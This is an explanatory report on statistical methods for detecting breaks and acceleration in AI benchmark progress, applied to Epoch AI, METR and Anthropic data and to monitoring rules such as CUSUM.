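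Because the search leaves out the ends of the series, it is less useful for early warning. In a monthly series four years long, it can't place a break in the last seven months. Hansen points out that the test has low power against breaks near the end of the data, which is the period that matters most for forecasting. Andrews devised a separate test for that period. It compares the errors in the last few observations with those in every earlier stretch of the same length.

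Even when a break is statistically significant, its date may be very uncertain. In Hansen's growth series, the best-fitting break was at the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982. Another gave an interval from mid-1981 to mid-2011, which covers most of the data but leaves out the best-fitting date. Hansen recommends calculating both intervals.

A test's result can also change as data are added or revised. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports mixed evidence of a slowdown since 1990. The conclusions varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. AI indices have the same weakness if their makers re-estimate old scores whenever they add a benchmark.

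### More than one break

A series may speed up and later slow down. A search for a single break can miss this pattern because one bend describes either change poorly. Casini and Perron note that a break is especially hard to find if the series then returns to its original behaviour.

For any given number of breaks, the best dates are those that minimise the total squared distance between the scores and their lines. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because there are 9,139 ways to place three breaks in 40 scores and 575,757 ways to place five. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents a much faster method. Forty scores contain only 820 possible unbroken segments, and the method computes the squared error of each just once. It then finds the best single break for the first 10 scores, the first 11 and so on, and uses those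 results to find the best pair of breaks, then the best three. At each stage it only has to choose where the last segment begins, because it has already found the best arrangement of everything before that point.

This method requires a separate line for each segment. When a trend changes pace without a jump, the lines must meet, so the fit of one segment depends on its neighbours. Doornik shows that the method then fits the wrong model, and proposes a search that repeatedly removes one break date and looks for a better replacement. This search was also faster in Doornik's simulations. If a series has two jumps and the analyst looks for only one break, the estimate settles on one of the true dates as data accumulate, but with two changes of slope it may settle on neither.

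An analyst can choose the number of breaks by testing for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on until a result is not significant. Casini and Perron warn that this procedure often stops too early. They recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a limit, usually five.

The alternative is to penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives each model a score, and the lowest score wins:

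BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

S is the model's sum of squared distances and p is the number of quantities the analyst estimated. In the example with 12 scores, adding a break reduces the first term by 12 ln(58.8/32) = 7.3. Each extra quantity adds ln 12, or about 2.5, to the penalty. If the analyst counts the new slope and the date of the break, the penalty rises by 5.0 and BIC favours the break. If the analyst also allows for a jump, the penalty rises by 7.5 and BIC narrowly favours the straight line.

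When BIC is used to choose whether to include a break, the false-alarm rate varies with the length of the series instead of staying at a fixed level such as 5 percent. With 12 scores and two extra quantities in the model, any break with an F above about 4.1 is accepted. That threshold is lower than the one for a date fixed in advance, although searching for the date calls for a higher one. With 200 scores, the F must be nearly 11. A break chosen by BIC in a short series may therefore fail a sup-F test. In the simulations that Casini and Perron cite, step-by-step testing estimated the number of breaks better than criteria like BIC.

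### Updating the odds with each new score

The methods so far analyze a series after it is complete. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that updates its estimates with every new observation. It assigns a probability to each possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last break.

When a score arrives, the computer calculates the probability density that each run length gave it, using only the earlier scores in that run. It multiplies each run length's probability by this density, so that run lengths which predicted the score well gain weight. It then moves a fixed share of the total probability to a run length of zero, in case a break comes next, and lengthens every other run by one. Finally, it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The fixed share is the *hazard rate*, the chance of a break at each step, and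 the analyst has to supply it.

Suppose the old line predicts the next score with a standard deviation of 2 points. A new regime could have almost any level, so its prediction has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the next score is 5 points above the old line, its probability density is 0.0088 under the old line and 0.035 under a new regime, about four times as high. If breaks occur once in 20 quarters on average, the probability that a new regime starts with this score rises from 5 percent before the score is known to 17 percent afterwards.

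That result depends heavily on the hazard rate. If the only evidence is one shift in about four years, the average gap between shifts could be anywhere from about nine months to 160 years. After the same surprising score, the probability of a break would be 0.6 percent with a 160-year gap and 67 percent with a nine-month gap. The choice of hazard rate matters less as scores accumulate, but quarterly scores accumulate slowly.

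A change of pace is harder to notice than a jump. One quarter after the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the score is only 1.75 points above the old trend line. The old trend predicts this score better than the new regime does, because the new regime's predictions are spread over a wide range. The estimated probability of a break therefore falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, even though a break has just occurred.

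Adams and MacKay tried the method on series with hundreds or thousands of time steps: measurements from a well, daily movements of the Dow Jones share index, and coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. They fixed the average gap between breaks at 250 trading days for the share index and 1,000 weeks for the disasters. The method assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution and that the old regime carries no information about the new one. Neither assumption suits AI scores well. An analyst can account for the trend by fitting a line within each run, but correlated errors are harder to remove.

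### When errors persist

In their basic forms, all of these methods assume that errors are independent. Successive AI scores probably share some of their errors, because models from one developer share training data and methods, and a flawed benchmark affects every model tested on it. Shared errors can put several scores in a row above the trend line, which then looks like the start of a faster trend.

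In Doornik's simulations, correlation between successive errors greatly increased the rate of false alarms. Each simulated series had 100 observations and no break. The test, which searches for the date of a change in slope, was designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, and it did so when the errors were independent. The rate rose to 41 percent when the correlation between successive errors was 0.5, and to 91 percent when it was 0.9.

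Analysts can correct for correlation between successive errors by increasing the estimated noise. In a long series, a correlation of 0.5 triples the variance of a fitted slope, which would reduce an F statistic of 16 to about 5. But the correlation is hard to estimate from a dozen scores. A real break left out of the model also produces long runs of errors with the same sign, so analysts can mistake the break for correlation and hide it with the correction.

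Many charts of AI progress include only models that beat every earlier one. This selection favours lucky scores, because a model whose score is 2 points too high by chance is more likely to set a record. It also makes the errors depend on each other. After one lucky score, the next few models may fail to beat it and so are left off the chart, which leaves a gap followed by an apparent leap.

The number of releases also affects the record score. If two equally good models come out in a quarter and noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score is on average 1.1 points too high. With ten such models, the highest is on average 3.1 points too high. If releases grew from two to ten per quarter over 18 months, the record would therefore rise by an extra 1.3 points a year even if no model became more capable. An analyst can allow for this by simulating scores for all the models, including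 those that set no record, and selecting the records from the simulated data in the same way before searching for a break. Fitting the trend to every model avoids the selection, but the trend then describes the typical release instead of the frontier.

A break is hardest to tell from noise when the shocks to a series never fade. In a *random walk with drift*, each value is the previous value plus an average gain plus a random shock, so one lucky quarter raises every later score. Such a series wanders away from any fixed trend line and looks like a succession of trends.

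Suppose that the average gain stays at 2 points a quarter, and that each quarter adds a permanent shock with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference in pace between consecutive six-quarter stretches then has a standard deviation of 4.6 points a year. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year would be only 1.5 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. Adding data helps more slowly than it does with independent errors, because the information grows in proportion to the length of the window instead of its cube. With 12 quarters on each side, F would be about 4.6, compared with 55 for independent errors.

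Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. In 1989 Pierre Perron showed that a steady trend with one real break can look like a random walk if the analyst ignores the break. His tests fixed the break dates in advance, at the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973. Critics replied that economists had picked those dates because they already knew what had happened. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* searched for the break date instead, and could not rule out a random walk for post-war output in five of seven rich countries, including the United States. Only Japan's output looked like a trend that had shifted.

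Even rejecting a random walk may not rule one out, because most tests with an unknown break date assume that a random walk has no break of its own, as Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) point out in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*. Some newer tests for a break work whether or not the series is a random walk. Doornik's, for example, searches once on the values and once on the changes from one value to the next, adjusts both for correlation, and keeps the larger result. Its false alarm rate stayed between about 3 and 6 percent with correlations from 0 to 0.9, and reached 11 percent with a random walk. Breaks are still hard to find in random walks. In Doornik's simulations, the test found a small change of slope in 70 percent of series with independent errors, but it found a change more than 12 times as large in only about half of random walks.

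AI capability scores probably contain both temporary and lasting errors. A lucky test run affects one score, while a discovery that makes training more efficient benefits every later model. A few years of scores can't show reliably which kind dominates, so an analyst who reports a break should check whether it is still statistically significant when either kind is assumed to dominate.

### Placebo dates

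Another check needs fewer assumptions about the errors. The analyst applies the same test to *placebo dates*, when nothing relevant happened, and sees whether the result for the date of interest is unusual by comparison. The placebo dates come from the same series, so persistent errors affect their results in the same way.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, used this check on public reactions to AI. Their model links monthly publications of US patents on AI to an index of Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. For each month of 2022, they took the 12 months before and after it and compared one model for the whole period with separate models for the two halves. Four of the months contained milestones (the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT), and the other eight served as placebos.

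February, a placebo month, ranked first of 12. April, when DALL-E 2 appeared, ranked second, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th. Splitting the data at April did improve the overall score, so someone who had tested only that month might have reported a break, even though a placebo month scored better. On average, milestones and placebos scored about the same.

The low rank of ChatGPT's release month is weaker evidence against a ChatGPT effect than it appears. The score combines how well the model fits patents and searches, and the month did badly because of the patents. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, so they could hardly have shown an effect within a year. On searches alone, the month ranks fifth. ChatGPT also came out on 30 November, so its first full month was December, which Rafe and Das counted as a placebo and which ranks second on searches.

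The design also had little power, as Rafe and Das acknowledge. Neighbouring months share almost all of their data, so the 12 results are far from independent. Even if they were independent, any given month would come first by chance one time in 12, or 8 percent, so no result could have met the usual 5 percent standard. Meeting that standard requires at least 19 placebo dates for each date of interest, preferably far enough from it that the suspected break does not affect them.

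## Has the pace of AI progress already changed?

Progress on AI benchmarks very probably sped up in 2024. It may have sped up again in late 2025, but the best evidence for a second change concerns one company, Anthropic, and includes models that outsiders can't test.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI found the 2024 break by scoring 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 on the ECI. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record, testing 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The date with the smallest total squared error was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year until then and by 15.5 points per year afterward, 1.85 times as fast.

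Resampling the data gave a 90 percent interval for the ratio of 1.3 to 3.1, so even the low end is a speed-up. The date was much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. A two-line fit had a better BIC than a one-line fit in about 80 percent of the resamples.

A BIC comparison doesn't fully account for the search for a break date. Epoch AI's published fit statistics imply an F-statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. Doornik's threshold for a break date found by searching is about 7, after a rough adjustment for having 17 scores, so the break passes the test if the errors are independent. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.5, F would fall to about 3, below the threshold.

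Only six of the 17 records came before the corner, and one of them, GPT-3.5, has an interval of 104 to 122 points. One later record may also have the wrong date. Gemini 1.5 Pro is listed at 132 points in May 2024, but in Epoch AI's newer data the May version has 127 points and the September version has 133. Dating a high score four months too early would tend to move the corner earlier.

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 percent in October 2024 according to Epoch AI. METR had already suspected this in its original 2025 report, which mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, though based on only six models. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. That nearly doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale, a much larger increase than Epoch AI's 40 percent, but some of the difference comes from METR's new tasks.

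### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's first analysis did not try a smooth curve, which might have fitted as well as the sharp bend. Its April 2026 report did try one, and the report's eight candidates are listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth.

| Curve | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of pace |
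| Optional corner | One line, or two if BIC prefers them | At most one break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

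Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared four versions of each measure. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series built from the records, one of them by drawing straight lines between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

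Epoch AI chose between curves with a *backtest*, which fits each curve to early data and scores its predictions against later data. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024 and predicted everything after that. Epoch AI then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors in the first six months of each forecast. To test how sensitive a ranking was to the data, it dropped one observation at a time (or a tenth of the days in a daily series) and counted every curve that came first in at least 5 percent of these trials as one of the best.

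The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves did about as well. The split also had some benefit of hindsight in the backtest, because a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have fitted a trend to reasoning models that hadn't come out yet.

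WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not trained models for these conditions. If so, the speed-up partly reflects what developers chose to train models to do. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

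### A jump can look like an earlier corner

Separating reasoning models from other models also helps to explain why the estimated break came several months before the first reasoning models. In newer data, through August 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend for reasoning models at 137.3 points on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the trend for other models at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate, much less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looks for.

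Two lines that must meet can't represent a jump, so the closest fit turns upward before the jump happens. Extending the two trends from the newer data makes them cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A corner in April is therefore roughly what one would expect from a jump in September followed by faster growth.

But non-reasoning models sped up as well. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points over the next eleven months, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score could be off by about 5 points, so the size of the speedup is uncertain. Still, some of the 2024 break looks like the end of a lull after GPT-4, which reasoning models alone can't explain. Heavier use of reinforcement learning could have helped both kinds of model.

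### Public models since 2024

Since September 2024, the best public score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line. Thirteen record-setting models make up that line, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The case for a second speed-up depends on the choice of dates. The record rose at 18 points a year between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5. It then did not change until at least 13 August, when the data end, and including those two months brings the rate back to 14 points a year. The trend predicted a record of 164.5 on that date, and the actual record was 162.5, well inside the 90 percent prediction interval.

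Time horizons were too noisy to show whether the pace of progress had changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But its error bars were so wide that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

### One model above the line

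Anthropic looks for acceleration in its own index, the AECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fits two lines to its record-setting models and reports the ratio of the second slope to the first. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI points aren't interchangeable with ECI points.

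The *slope ratio* became prominent in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of Anthropic's earlier record-setting models, up to Opus 4.6, had risen by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

Because only one model is far above the line, the ratio depends almost entirely on when the second line starts. If it starts at the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview gained the extra 5.8 points in two months, and the ratio is about 3.6. The ratio falls to 2.2 if the second line starts at the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and to 1.8 if it starts at the beginning of October 2025.

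A single model was also not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a change of pace. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only a point above the old trend line. This seemed to favour a jump, or even no lasting change, and some commentators took it as a sign that Mythos hadn't sped up Anthropic's research. The evidence is weak, because Opus 4.7 was probably too far along by then to benefit much from Mythos, and it was not the company's most capable model.

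### TasteVal and the compute multiplier

A much sharper break appears in a test of research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test describes each experiment in words and interprets the result. Claude Opus 4.8 always writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a chip used for training AI. Each run is limited to 40 hours of chip time, and a hidden set of test data determines the final score.

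The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts. At least two worked on each task, under the same limits as the models, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

The *compute multiplier* is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score. If the expert passed that score after 4 hours and the model used all 40 hours, the multiplier is 0.1. A multiplier of 2 is worth as much as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast, so the measure matters to a company whose research is limited by computing power.

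Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when released. They searched for a break in the trend and found one at 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2, with a p-value below 0.001. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (95 percent interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

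The final scores of the same models, however, doubled relative to the expert's every 14.6 months, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

The two results are compatible because progress slows within an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches half of the final score after 2 hours, 90 percent after 20 hours and all of it after 40. A model that ends at half the expert's score has a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05, and one that ends at 90 percent has a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5. Between the two models, the final score rises 1.8-fold while the multiplier rises tenfold. Steady gains in the final score can therefore produce a sudden acceleration in the multiplier as models approach the expert's level.

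Another possible artefact, from switching between references, is less likely. The expert baseline can't rank very weak models or separate very strong ones, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of GPT-4, the expert or Claude Opus 5 is closest in time. The switches fall around the end of 2024 and in mid-2026, well away from the break.

A comparison with the ECI suggests that the break is mostly specific to this skill, or to this way of measuring it. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. At the public frontier's pace of 14 points a year, a 15.7-point gain takes about 13 months and a 4.6-point gain about 4 months. Nearly all of TasteVal's speed-up would therefore have occurred even if general capability had kept improving at the same pace.

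The tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and removed the validation data on four of them, the multipliers of two models each fell by about half. These similar drops give no reason to think that progress has been slower on messier tasks, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a second speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and measures of algorithmic efficiency.

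METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a rough judgement, although thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls it a confidence interval. METR's 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies only to growth in the AECI, an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because it also covers doubts about whether the index captures what matters.

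Much of the evidence for a change of pace comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi writes that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos with no change of pace. In thezvi's view, adding the internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

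It should be possible to tell the two accounts apart by then. If the old pace was 13.6 AECI points a year, a year at 1.9 times that pace would put Anthropic about 12 points above the old trend, while a single jump at Mythos would leave it about 6 points above.

Adding internal models to a series can make progress appear to speed up if the older models are dated by release and the newest by the end of training. If release usually comes three months after training, the newest models appear three months too early, which adds 3.4 points at the old pace. Analysts can avoid this by dating every model the same way. Even if METR had made this mistake, a three-month delay would account for less than a third of the 12 points.

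Epoch AI's public scores offer a partial check. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was 22 points a year, 1.7 times as high. Anthropic set no further record by mid-August, and including that period lowers the ratio to about 1.4. The public scores also suggest a speed-up, but a smaller and less certain one than METR's result.

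They also show that Anthropic started from behind. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points below GPT-5, which had come out the month before, whereas Claude Fable 5 led the field. During METR's baseline period, the best model from any company improved by about 15 points a year, faster than Anthropic's 13. A slow baseline makes any later pace look faster, and a company that is catching up can copy methods the leader had to discover. METR assessed no other company, and for these reasons some of Anthropic's acceleration may not be acceleration in AI as a whole.

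The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is another limitation. Naam argues that benchmarks favour these tasks and so make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work, where internal data from Google and OpenAI show slower gains. Those data don't refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, but they are a reason not to assume that a doubled pace on the AECI means a doubled pace of useful research.

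### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

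METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers can see where the public argument is incomplete. The redacted material may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

An earlier episode shows why access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR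 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Competing explanations

**Larger training runs** are an obvious possible cause of the acceleration, since more computing power generally produces better models. A company that suddenly trained a much larger model would progress faster for a while, then slow down again once spending returned to its usual trend. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, though compute could still have contributed to progress at its usual rate. Readers largely have to take METR's word for this, but Anthropic records its training compute directly, and METR saw the records.

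**A temporary gain from reinforcement learning** fits the 2024 break well. When reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by spending 9 percent more in total. Once it takes up half, the same increase requires a budget five and a half times as large. Early gains are therefore cheap, but later ones depend on growth in the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* gives this as a reason to expect progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

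The slowdown had not clearly arrived by August 2026, since the public ECI record was still within the range that the trend predicted. METR also found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding because its view of the limits had changed several times as it received more data. Forecasters also cannot tell a temporary gain from a permanent one until the temporary gain runs out.

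**Better tools around the model** could also raise scores. Marcus attributes many of the gains of early 2026 to code interpreters, automatic checking and other software that works alongside a model. Such gains would benefit users but wouldn't mean that training methods were advancing faster. This explanation is less convincing for TasteVal, which gave most models the same simple setup and always used the same coding model.

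**A change in the mix of companies** can make total growth accelerate even if no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share rose. Similarly, the ECI record bends upward when a company that improves faster overtakes the leader. A change in mix can't explain METR's result, which is based on one company throughout.

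**Self-reinforcing research** is the explanation with the largest consequences. AI helps to improve AI, and the improved AI then helps more. METR judged that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It reached this view partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute. Interviews and staff surveys were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace. However, there is no comparable company working without AI, so METR could not observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without it.

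How much AI added by causing "most of the speed-up" depends on where in METR's range the speed-up falls. AI added at least 50 percent of the old pace if progress doubled, but may have added as little as 15 percent of it if progress rose only 1.3-fold.

AI could also contribute to faster progress without creating a self-sustaining loop. If AI tools doubled researchers' output once and then stopped improving, progress would settle at a new steady pace, and the AECI would follow a second straight line. In a loop, each generation of models would speed up research more than the last one did, and the AECI would curve upward. The rise in the estimated ratio from 1.7 to 1.9 is compatible with such a curve, but it is equally compatible with a fixed new pace that METR can now measure better with a few additional models, since both estimates lie well within the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

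## How soon would a new acceleration be noticed, and how often would the alarm be false?

An analyst watching for the next acceleration can't test the data just once, as with a finished series, but has to repeat the test as new scores arrive, and noise can cause a false alarm each time. If the analyst repeats a standard test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every equal batch of data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a series whose trend never changes is 14 percent after five tests and 25 percent after twenty. Testing less often reduces this risk but delays the detection of a real acceleration.

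### A trial on artificial data

The real record contains too few accelerations to show how well a monitoring rule works, so Ho and colleagues generated artificial histories with known accelerations. In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years. Capability rises by 0.35 units a year until the start of 2027 and by a multiple of that afterwards, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Thirty benchmarks get harder at the original pace throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5 and 95 percent count.

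The detection procedure uses only these scores. It estimates each model's capability, fits two lines to the leading models' estimates, joined at the point that gives the best fit, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above a set threshold counts as an acceleration.

When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the procedure detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one.

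But the procedure reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the histories that had none. The false alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

Such frequent false alarms also make the fast detection less impressive, because a rule that often goes off without an acceleration will sometimes go off by chance just after a real one begins, and that counts as a quick success. Three months after the pace doubles in the example settings, capability is only 0.09 units above the old trend, less than twice the noise in a single model's capability. Such chance alarms may partly explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little.

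On real scores, the procedure found the April 2024 break. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Ho and colleagues used a threshold of 2, so their rule would have missed the best-documented acceleration so far.

### Why a slope threshold misfires

The rule depends on the size of the slope ratio but not on its uncertainty. Suppose that quarterly scores rise by 8 points a year, or 2 points a quarter, that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the corner may fall one quarter before the newest score, the estimated pace doubles when that score is 4 points above the trend line's value at the corner, instead of the expected 2. Noise will push the score at least that high 16 percent of the time, because it only has to add one standard deviation. Over four quarterly checks, the chance of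 at least one false alarm is 50 percent.

The yearly chance of a false alarm would be 9 percent with noise of 1 point and 77 percent with noise of 4 points, so the false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold on the ratio depends on the noise. Requiring two scores after the corner would cut the chance of a false alarm at each check from 16 percent to 1.3 percent, but it would mean waiting another quarter.

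A much higher threshold also prevents most false alarms. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose that all developers use a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose it to be compatible with the three main companies' safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, refers to a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

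The proposed rule divides a company's gain between two leading models by the time between their releases, then compares that rate with the earlier one. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier rate of 16.4, which is below the threshold of five. If each score had an error of about 2 points, the error in the ratio would be about 0.5, so noise would almost never cause a false alarm when the pace hadn't changed. But the rule would also almost never detect a doubled pace, which is the level named in Anthropic's own policy.

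### What one alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose the chance of an acceleration was 10 percent and the rule detects 90 percent of real accelerations. In 1,000 such situations, 100 contain an acceleration, and 90 of those set off the alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 38 percent, 342 of the 900 situations without an acceleration also set it off. Of the 432 alarms, 90 are real, so an alarm raises the chance of an acceleration from 10 to about 21 percent.

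The chance that an alarm signals a real acceleration would be 42 percent with the lowest false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found, and 16 percent with the highest. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence. It lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10 percent to just under 2 percent, if the rule does detect nine accelerations in ten.

A second alarm from another index raises the chance that the acceleration is real to about 38 percent if the two indices' errors are independent. If the second index repeats 70 percent of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to 25 percent. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its four measures, but these measures share many models and types of task, so they provide less evidence than three independent alarms would.

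Some simulations give better results. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, reports a detector that finds 92 percent of true cases at a medium noise level, with 8 percent false alarms. If the chance of a true case were 10 percent beforehand, one alarm would raise it to 56 percent. However, Orban did not test the detector on real AI scores, and it looks for a *jolt* rather than a new acceleration. A jolt is a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. Exponential growth always has a positive third derivative, so a series that steadily doubles every year would always count as a jolt. Third derivatives are also very hard to estimate from noisy scores. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the third difference of four successive scores has an error of about 9 points.

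### Adding up small surprises

Ho and colleagues call their own procedure ad hoc and suggest methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. One of the oldest is the cumulative-sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far new scores exceed the old trend:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

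Here z is the gap between the new score and the old trend, in standard deviations of the noise. The analyst subtracts an allowance k, often 0.5, so that the total tends to fall when nothing has changed. The total can't go below zero, because otherwise a run of poor scores could hide a later acceleration. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold h.

In the following run, k is 0.5, h is 4 and the noise is 2 points. The true pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year after quarter 4.

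| Quarter | Old trend | Score | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 101 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | 107 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 106 | 105 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 108 | 109 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 112 | 117 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
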